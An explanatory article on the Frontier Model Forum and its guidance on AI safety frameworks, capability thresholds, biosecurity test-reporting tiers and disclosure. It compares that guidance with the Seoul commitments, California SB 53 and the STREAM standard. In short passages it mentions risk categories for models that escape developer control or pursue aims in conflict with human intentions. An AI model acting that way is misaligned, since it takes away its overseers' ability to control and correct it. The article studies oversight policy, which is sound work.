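# The Frontier Model Forum on what AI safety frameworks should contain and disclose

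## The Forum, its members and its publications

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that six large AI developers fund and control: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them founded it in July 2023. It writes guidance for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The guidance covers how to look for severe dangers in those models and what to do if a company finds one. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its main concerns include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

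Some of this guidance covers how much a developer should disclose to the public, outside experts, rival firms and governments about the dangers it finds. An industry body that writes such guidance invites the suspicion that its members will set themselves an easy standard.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states in advance which risks it will test for, at what point it will act, and how. Its main part is the capability threshold, a model ability that would create unacceptable risk if the developer added no safeguards.

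In a typical hypothetical case, a developer writes that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide someone with only basic training in biology through making a known pathogen. The developer tests each new model for this before release. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must block such answers, guard the model's weights (the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run) more tightly, and hold back the release until both protections work. The developer writes this down early because the decision gets harder once the model is finished and a launch date is set.

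Anthropic published an early safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 developers with such a framework, half of them Forum members. It listed five elements that these frameworks usually contain: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governance. It put transparency under governance, along with third-party assessments. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks using a somewhat more specific checklist, which had a separate entry for the conditions under which a company would halt its deployment plans.

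In 2025 the Forum still used the term "frontier AI safety frameworks". It now mostly leaves out the word "safety" but means the same documents.

### Founders, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2023) and also by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), from that September, companies promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards.

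Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. That day, the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. To join, a firm must show that it can build or deploy such models at scale. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a firm can be eligible even if its models are some way behind the leading ones. The Forum says it chose this threshold to include more of the firms that could contribute.

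The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page adds conditions on safety. Applicants must have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, must support outside research, and must commit to at least three years of funding. They must also publicly disclose their guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks. This last condition is the closest thing to a disclosure duty in the membership rules, but it covers only the guidelines, so a member could meet it without publishing any test results.

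The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Chris Meserole has been its executive director since October 2023. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, shows $2 million in membership dues, which made up nearly all of its income. The Forum spent about half that amount. Its revenue rose to $3 million the following year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

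Each voting member appoints one director to the board. The annual report names six, one per firm, and most of them hold policy or public affairs jobs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders had also promised an advisory board to help guide strategy, but neither the mission page nor the annual report lists one. So the people who oversee the Forum's guidance all work for companies whose conduct it covers. Nobody on the board therefore has the job of asking for more disclosure than the firms would like, though this doesn't make the guidance wrong.

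The Forum has three mandates:

1. to identify best practices and support the development of standards;
2. to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
3. to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

Under the second, it now manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research with $12 million from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The third bears most directly on disclosure, and it names civil society and academia alongside industry and government.

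Membership appears not to have changed recently. A Forum brief from May 2026 names the same six firms, and the Forum's *Publications* page, whose newest entry is dated 31 July 2026, lists no departures and no new members after Amazon and Meta.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that three of the Forum's six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to launch a separate standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had confirmed earlier that month that such work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body's standards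 would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, though its enforcement powers remain undefined.

Meta apparently opposes the proposed standards body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump to reject the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). If the new body starts work, its role will overlap with the Forum's first mandate, and the Forum's members will disagree about whether it should exist.

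### The Seoul commitments

The promise to publish safety frameworks comes from an agreement made outside the Forum, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the opening of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 companies that signed. They include all six Forum members and firms that have never belonged to it, such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025. Meserole welcomed the commitments on the Forum's behalf and said it would help put them into practice.

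The companies agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first six, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain their safeguards, state what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, keep improving all of this, and assign responsibility for it within the company. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

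Most, but not all, of the original sixteen complied. Ten appear in the Forum's April 2025 count of published frameworks, and METR noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

Under Paragraph VII, the companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share more detailed, non-public information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for all six Forum members is the United States.

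This wording makes transparency the rule for risk assessments and safeguards as well as the framework itself, but the exceptions greatly weaken that commitment. One exception is meant to keep dangerous knowledge from the public, and the other to protect the company from its competitors. An outsider who notices a gap in a published document cannot tell which one accounts for it. It is also unclear whether the test of proportion applies to both exceptions or just to commercial secrets. If it applies just to commercial secrets, any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding information.

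The provision on governments is even weaker. Companies "will" be transparent with the public but "should" share more with trusted actors, and the paragraph doesn't specify what they must share or when. It also doesn't specify who should weigh the competing considerations, so in practice the company does.

Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company with no outside involvement could comply by saying so.

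The commitments are voluntary, as are newer pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan at the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Four of those six firms belong to the Forum.

### What the Forum publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs, which are short papers on one topic each. Its five technical reports describe in more detail how companies put frameworks into practice. It has also sent five public comments to US government bodies that had asked for views, and testified once before Congress, at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security in June 2026. The Forum says it does not lobby.

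None of these documents is binding. Five of the 18 briefs have the word "preliminary" in their titles, and the annual report describes one of them as reflecting "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". On its home page, the Frontier Model Forum calls its first technical report "a snapshot of current practices". The membership criteria require firms to take part in workshops and pay their dues, but not to follow the guidance.

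The Forum's documents matter partly because it wants its work to feed into formal standards. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page includes "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among the things the Forum hopes to create. In Seoul, signatories also promised to "take into account emerging best practice", and the Forum, whose first mandate is to identify best practice, is well placed to say what that is. A brief that asks for little disclosure could therefore lower what regulators and the public come to expect, even of companies that never agreed to it.

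The publications and announcements that matter most for disclosure are these:

- **31 July 2024:** *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief on testing.
- **8 November 2024:** *Components of Safety Frameworks*, the brief on what a framework should contain.
- **7 February 2025:** *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief.
- **18 March 2025:** *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the results of biological safety tests by who should see them.
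- **28 March 2025:** the announcement of an agreement under which member firms share information about threats and weaknesses.
- **22 April to 4 August 2025:** four technical reports on putting frameworks into practice, the last of them on third-party assessments.
- **13 February 2026:** *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a fifth technical report.
- **12 May 2026:** *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief.

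### Two reasons for keeping quiet

The Forum's caution about publishing is based on two ideas from biosecurity. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information reaches people who could do harm with it. If a company published the exact questions on which its model gave useful help with a dangerous virus, along with the answers, malicious readers could use the safety report as a manual. An attention hazard can arise without such detail, when someone draws notice to a dangerous possibility that a malicious reader might otherwise have overlooked, for example by announcing that experts are especially worried about a little-known technique.

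The AI Safety Fund paid for two research projects that illustrate the first idea. One produced the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Its makers offer the dataset to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field. The other produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. When the annual report appeared, that dataset and its accompanying research papers were still waiting for an information hazard review.

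These are serious reasons, and few people would argue for publishing everything in biology, but the reasons are hard to check. Outsiders cannot judge whether a test result is too dangerous to release without seeing it, so they must take the company's word for it unless a trusted third party can see the result. Attention hazards are the harder of the two to handle, because deleting the technical details does not remove them. The argument for withholding is weaker for broad statements. Developers have already said publicly that biological weapons are a main concern, so a company reveals little by saying that it tested for them, how thoroughly, and whether the model crossed the threshold.

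Most of the disagreement is over how much to disclose between that level and the full data. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists detailed requests, including the location and owner of the computing cluster on which a company trains a model, the security measures there, and how many weeks the internal and external testers will have. Some of these details would be useful to spies, but the number of weeks would mostly help people judge the quality of the testing. A disclosure rule has to separate these two kinds of information and settle who should learn what and who decides.

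## The 2024 brief on what a framework should contain

In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its first account of what a safety framework should contain, and therefore of what a developer should tell the public before a dangerous capability appears. The short brief is based on the Seoul commitments, members' own frameworks and advice from experts. The Forum called it a "preliminary consensus" among its members. Only a handful of firms had published a framework by then, and the Forum cited four of these frameworks as examples, three of them from members.

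### The five components

**Risk identification.** A framework should analyse the risks from a model's abilities in CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The firm should also explain how it will assess those risks accurately, for example through threat modelling, which means working out step by step how someone could use the model to do harm. Members agreed only on these two domains. The Forum mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible third but saw no "broad consensus" on adding any. A firm could therefore follow the brief fully without disclosing whether it tests for models that escape its control.

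**Thresholds.** The firm should define clear thresholds, both for stronger safeguards and for unacceptable risk, and give its reasons for choosing them.

The firm should describe how it will assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and when it will test. It might test before release, during training, or each time a model's relevant capabilities grow by a set factor, such as two, four or six.

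**Mitigation.** The firm should describe the safeguards it plans at each threshold. If it has no effective safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold, it commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". The Forum wrote that every existing framework contained this commitment. The commitment is weaker than the Seoul text, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy such a model at all, and it doesn't mention use of the model inside the company.

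The **governance** component covers how the firm makes sure it follows its framework, who oversees this, how it changes the framework, and which outsiders helped write it.

### How strongly the Forum asks for disclosure

The brief's requests vary considerably in strength. The table lists the main ones from strongest to weakest, alongside the Seoul commitments as reproduced in AGORA.

| Wording in the brief | What the firm would disclose | Seoul commitments |
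|---|---|---|
| "should" | Thresholds and the reasons for them | The same, plus specific examples of intolerable situations |
| "should" | How and when it will assess risks | Public transparency, with the two general exceptions |
| "should, to the extent possible" | Planned safeguards | Public transparency, with the same exceptions |
| "should", "as appropriate" | Oversight mechanisms and the process for updates | Public transparency, with the same exceptions |
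| "should consider", "as appropriate" | Information about its risk assessments and evaluations | Public transparency, with the same exceptions |
| "should also consider" | When it will make important changes to the framework public | Companies "will" explain changes of approach publicly, with reasons |
| "may" | Commitments that ensure internal compliance | Public transparency, with the same exceptions |

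The requests are firmest for a company's plans and get weaker for information about what it actually found or did.

Governments had already accepted some of the qualifications. The Forum wants firms to describe safeguards only in as much detail as keeps them effective, which closely matches the Seoul exception for disclosures that would increase risk. This limit is sensible because a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. The Forum also asks firms to say how outsiders were involved "if applicable", and the Seoul text uses the similar phrase "if at all".

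Other qualifications are the Forum's own, and the one on test results matters most. Under the Seoul commitments, a company publishes unless it has a reason not to, but the brief only asks it to *consider committing* to share information *as appropriate*. A company that considered this and decided against it would still have followed the brief. The Forum's reasons for caution are security, information hazards and evaluation contamination. Contamination happens when published test questions end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. The Forum does not list commercial secrecy, though its list is open-ended.

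The Forum also narrowed the request about outsiders. The Seoul text covers their role in assessing models and checking whether a company follows its framework. The Forum asks mainly about their role in writing the framework, and adds external oversight "as appropriate". It left out the request that companies share with their home governments the details they withhold from the public, and it mentions governments only as possible advisers on thresholds.

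The brief did not release the signatories from their Seoul commitments. Its footnotes match each component to paragraphs of the Seoul text, so one could read it as a drafting guide for firms that had already made those commitments. But the Forum also offered it as a starting point for firms writing their first framework. A firm that had not signed in Seoul and relied on the brief alone would take on weaker disclosure duties than the signatories have.

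### Thresholds and baselines

Three Forum publications from 2025 added detail to the second component. The first, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explained why most firms define their thresholds by capability and compared this approach with two alternatives.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a very large model may be harmless. The Forum would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself, as when aviation regulators set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct measure. Aviation regulators can base it on long experience of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since they are closer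 to the harm than computation and easier to measure than risk. However, they can miss how people will use a model after its release.

A capability threshold helps outsiders only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members used slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. It acknowledged that "significant" is ambiguous and that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much.

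Firms also differed on what to compare the model with. Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used other publicly available research and tools. Two firms could therefore follow their own frameworks and reach opposite verdicts on equally capable models.

The choice of comparison is part of a wider problem that the Frontier Model Forum left open in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). A firm can measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, or against a moving one, which counts only the risk its model adds to what already exists.

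The danger of a moving baseline is what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon by 5 per cent over what was possible just before, no single release would look alarming, but after fifteen releases the chance would have doubled. With a fixed baseline, a firm may have to hold back a model even though its rivals already offer the same dangerous help. The firm would then lose business and may protect nobody.

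By then three members had clauses in their frameworks about what happens if competitors are less careful:

- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similar system without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.
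- **Anthropic** could reconsider its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It promised to remain more cautious than that rival and to argue for regulation.
- **Google** wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with what other tools already made possible.

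The Forum suggested that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current baseline across the industry, and share enough about their safeguards "either publicly or privately" to make that possible. A firm with a moving baseline like this has to know what safeguards its rivals use. Private sharing would be enough for that, but it would leave the public unable to check the firm's reasoning.

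The Forum now saw a consensus "emerging" on autonomy. It described models that pursue aims in conflict with human intentions, and systems that fully automate AI research. But it said only that each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains, so a member could still leave out autonomy.

### Governance briefs and the promise to halt

In November 2024 the Forum also promised briefs on "specific governance and transparency mechanisms". These might cover a firm's internal checks on whether it follows its framework, checks by third parties, and the publication of safety evaluations and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests).

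Judging by the titles on the Frontier Model Forum's publications list, no such brief had appeared by the end of July 2026. When the Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it named transparency mechanisms as part of governance, but the further reports it planned were on risks and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. The report on third-party assessments covers one of the promised subjects. The reporting tiers of March 2025 cover another, but only for biology. The Forum has published nothing devoted to how a company should show the public that it is following its own framework.

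The 2024 brief's statement that every framework contains a commitment to halt is also too old to show what members promise in 2026. It described the few frameworks that existed in November 2024, and the largest developers have since rewritten theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already covers OpenAI's second version and Google DeepMind's third. Even where the commitment remains, the clauses on competitors weaken it. A firm must halt when its safeguards fall short of what its framework requires, so if it is allowed to lower the requirement because a rival has been careless, it might never have to halt.

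### The charge of weak norms

Critics argue that firms writing their own guidance on disclosure will describe what they already do as best practice. These critics are mostly talking about self-regulation in general or about company frameworks, and none of those discussed here makes this criticism of the Forum's briefs.

According to Stan, Bill Gates and Nick Clegg both criticised self-regulation in September 2026. Gates said it is not enough for AI. Clegg had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when he was Meta's president of global affairs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, in the UK government's announcement, but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

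People who study the frameworks make more specific criticisms, which Pistillo (2025) sorts into three groups in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*: the frameworks are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify from outside. One vague phrase is OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable observers could interpret differently. The British government had earlier recommended a stricter test, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. The Forum more or less conceded this point four months later, when it said that judging what counts as "significant" help is inherently subjective.

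Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing today's thresholds with a standard list of early warning capabilities. He suggests that the Forum could take the lead by building an initial consensus among developers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve companies and finds little independent oversight in them. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The paper says that the discretion companies keep may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. The Forum's brief did little to counter this, since it said only that frameworks "may" include internal compliance commitments.

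The Forum's reply has to be pieced together from its documents. One part is that much of the guidance is "preliminary" because the science is young. Another, which the Forum argued in April 2025, is that a common structure lets outsiders compare companies. This is a fair defence of the five components, but outsiders also need results to compare companies properly, and the brief calls for few. The Forum also wrote in June 2025 that developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and that this decision requires "inclusive public discourse".

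Members can also point out that they have asked for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent proposals from five Forum members: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes a flurry of "urgent" calls for regulation, but under a heading that ends "without clear rules". According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight for their planned standards body at first. They went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

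Some outsiders defend self-regulation on its merits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls September's voluntary White House agreement a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open.

### What the law requires

One practical way to test the charge is to compare the Forum's suggestions with new laws. If the laws require much more, the Forum set a low bar, at least by legislators' standards.

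The clearest case is *California SB 53* (2025), which requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects. Several match the Forum's components, such as thresholds, safeguards and updates. Others go further, including the security of model weights, the use of third-party assessors and risks from models that the company uses only internally.

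The law also makes compulsory several things that the Forum had left to a firm's judgement:

- Where the Forum wrote that firms "may" list their commitments on internal compliance, the law requires a description of the governance practices that ensure the framework is carried out.
- Where firms "should consider" noting when they will publish important changes, the law gives them 30 days and demands a justification.
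- Where firms "should consider" a commitment to share information about assessments, the law requires summaries of the assessments and their results when a model is released.

The legislators credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. This is probably the most authoritative version of the criticism that voluntary disclosure has fallen short, and it too concerns voluntary reporting in general.

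California law lets companies redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds are broad, and the law does not require companies to weigh them against the public's interest in the information. But companies must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders should therefore usually be able to tell whether a company withheld something for safety or commercial reasons, which they cannot do under the Seoul commitments.

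A company that breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). This could backfire by giving companies a reason to make vague promises instead of precise ones. The law only requires a company to describe its approach, and how detailed the description must be is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the law passed, treats the level of detail as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

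Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they also dropped a requirement for third-party audits and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

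The European Union relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a draft that Pistillo quotes, companies promised to make their frameworks available to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The final version, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), encourages agreements to share safety information with "proportionate protection of sensitive information". The public gets summaries where necessary, so outsiders may learn less than they do under California's rules, while the regulator may learn more.

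There is little sign that any of these laws took its wording from the Forum. The Californian bill's sponsors traced its requirements to a state-commissioned expert report and to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Forum is not among the bill's listed supporters or opponents, though other industry groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The sponsors did argue that the bill was in line with what companies had already promised voluntarily, so the practice of publishing frameworks helped make the law possible.

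The Forum may gain influence through California's law, which requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards. The law doesn't specify who decides what the industry's consensus is, and the Forum is an obvious candidate. A company could cite the 2024 brief to defend a thin account of its oversight arrangements, for example, but not to avoid publishing its test results or its reasons for changing the framework, which the law directly requires.

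## What the Forum would disclose about safety tests

In its 2024 brief, the Forum asked firms only to consider sharing their test results. Its guidance became much more specific in March 2025, but only for biology. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts what a developer learns from a biological safety test into three reporting tiers: public, trusted networks and private. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (attempts to get harmful help out of a model) and uplift studies (measurements of how much better people do at a task with the model than without it).

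The Forum had written about disclosing tests once before, in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), which recommended a "nuanced approach". Its one concrete suggestion was to publish some of a test's prompts and hide the rest, so that experts could judge the test but later models could not memorise it.

### The three tiers

The public tier has 11 items. A developer should publish the question the test was meant to answer, the field of biology, the type of test, the expertise of any human participants, the model it tested, how it analysed the results, the main findings and the limitations. For a benchmark, it should add one example question with dangerous details, such as the name of a virus, blanked out. If the benchmark is already public, the developer should report its methods and results in full. The Forum reasons that these disclosures let outside experts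 assess the work and perhaps repeat it, at little risk.

Developers may share more with trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. The additional material includes full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to improve the model's performance. These details help specialists build better tests, but they could also help an attacker choose a plan. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private even from these networks. The Forum doesn't explain who decides which networks to trust or set a minimum that developers must share with them.

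The private tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to make it better at biology, and private question sets. This information should go only to those who need it to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. A developer may tell others about a weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Besides danger, the Forum cites "proprietary concerns" about training data as a reason for these restrictions, and it lets developers keep a benchmark from the public because they own it. As with the Seoul commitments, outsiders cannot tell for which reason a developer has withheld something.

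All three tiers follow a precautionary rule that information should be shared more widely only when there is "high confidence" that it will not create an information or attention hazard. Doubt is therefore a reason not to publish, which is the opposite of the rule in the Seoul commitments. Doubt is common in a field this young, and the developer usually judges whether there is enough confidence to share. Still, the Forum has already set a default for each item, so a developer that follows the brief would struggle to justify leaving out, for example, the limitations of its test.

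The defaults can change with the result, however. The Forum marks eight of its 18 items as results-dependent, including four in the public tier: the model's name, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. In footnotes, it also allows developers to be vague about the branch of biology and the participants if the results are worrying.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes a private benchmark of 200 questions about rescuing failed virology experiments, on which virologists average 40 per cent. The developer decides in advance that a model scoring above 60 per cent would cross its capability threshold. Real developers usually rely on several tests together. The table shows roughly what each audience could learn under the brief if the model scored 20 per cent, below the threshold, or 75 per cent, above it.

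| Audience | Model scores 20 per cent | Model scores 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The model's name, the type of test, one question with the virus blanked out, the model's and the virologists' scores, the risk level and the test's limitations | Possibly just the overall risk level |
| Trusted networks | Also the full threat model, how the developer wrote and marked the questions, and what it did to raise the score | Some of the same material, but less of the threat model if the threat is very severe |
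| The developer, and others who must act | Also all 200 questions and any biology training data | The same, plus any specific weakness and how to exploit it |

The Forum permits developers to disclose almost nothing in the case shown in the top right-hand cell, but doesn't require it. Researchers "may choose" to keep most of the potentially harmful information private, so a developer could still publish the 75 per cent. The Forum's advice on naming the model is inconsistent. It says developers should name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help, but also advises against naming one with an exploitable weakness that would greatly increase the risk.

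Some experts wanted developers to disclose more when a model scores low. A developer that reports a score of 20 per cent is in effect making an "inability safety claim", the Forum's term for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check that claim, and the developer has less to hide if it is true.

### Less information when the danger is greater

Under this scheme, the public may learn the least about the most dangerous models. A high score brings the promises in a safety framework into force, and that is when outsiders would most want to know how far the model is over the threshold and whether the new safeguards are good enough.

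The reply is that the two cases pose different information hazards. If a weak model's answers about a virus are mostly wrong, an attacker would learn very little from them. A strong model's answers might work, and a detailed account of the test could show which prompts and tools produce them. Even disclosing only that the model is good at this could attract people who would misuse it.

That argument is convincing for the answers, the threat model and the prompts that worked. It is much less convincing for the number of questions, the virologists' score or the time the developer spent checking its safeguards, which are no more dangerous to publish when the model does well. Readers can also guess the result if a developer publishes full details for its weak models and only a risk level for a strong one.

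Testers can disclose a lot after a high score. In April 2026, SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. It publicly reported that the model outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's fixed question sets. It also named the model, gave the dates of its access and compared the results with those of other leading models.

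### How hard the testers tried

A test score depends heavily on how hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can give the model tools such as web search, let it try several times, connect it to software that breaks a task into steps, or train it further on biology. Without elicitation, a low score may understate what the model can do.

Many experts wanted developers to make these methods public. The Forum put them in the trusted tier, explaining in a footnote that there was "not sufficient consensus" for the public one. It suggested developers could publish a rough version, such as the number of hours spent or the general kind of technique.

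Instructions for getting the most out of a model are also useful to attackers, so the security concern is real. But the Forum kept an item out of the public tier by default when there was disagreement, so even a minority could block its publication. The Forum doesn't identify the objectors, but it says the brief reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms, which would face more criticism if outsiders could see how thoroughly they test.

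*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* already criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for doing too little to elicit their models' capabilities, and so underestimating them. It also criticizes the companies for sharing too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem is.

### The STREAM standard

Later in 2025, researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI proposed a more demanding standard for public reports. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The score measures only how well the developer reports a test, so a report on a poor test could still score well.

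STREAM overlaps with the Forum's public tier. For example, both call for a sample question with the dangerous parts blanked out, and STREAM cites the Forum's brief on information hazards. They differ on elicitation. Under STREAM, a developer must at least disclose how it prompted the model, how it sampled the answers, and which tools and supporting software it used. For full credit, it must also disclose the limits on computing resources and describe any data used for extra training.

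STREAM also handles confidential details better. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then vouches for it in a statement in the model report. Under the Forum's brief, a developer may show its methods to a trusted network, but the public never learns what the network thought of them. A statement like STREAM's gives away no dangerous information, so the information-hazard argument doesn't justify leaving it out.

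Some STREAM criteria have no counterpart in any of the Forum's tiers. These criteria cover what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. Disclosing this information would not help anyone make a weapon, though some of it could embarrass a company.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two researchers scored the report separately, and the whole group then settled disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams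 for comment.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one benchmark, but their accounts of individual benchmarks generally met far fewer. OpenAI's account of one benchmark at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's accounts met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

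The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the humans had faced a harder format on one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one right answer. When SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model must find every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, an improvement that OpenAI's choice of format had hidden.

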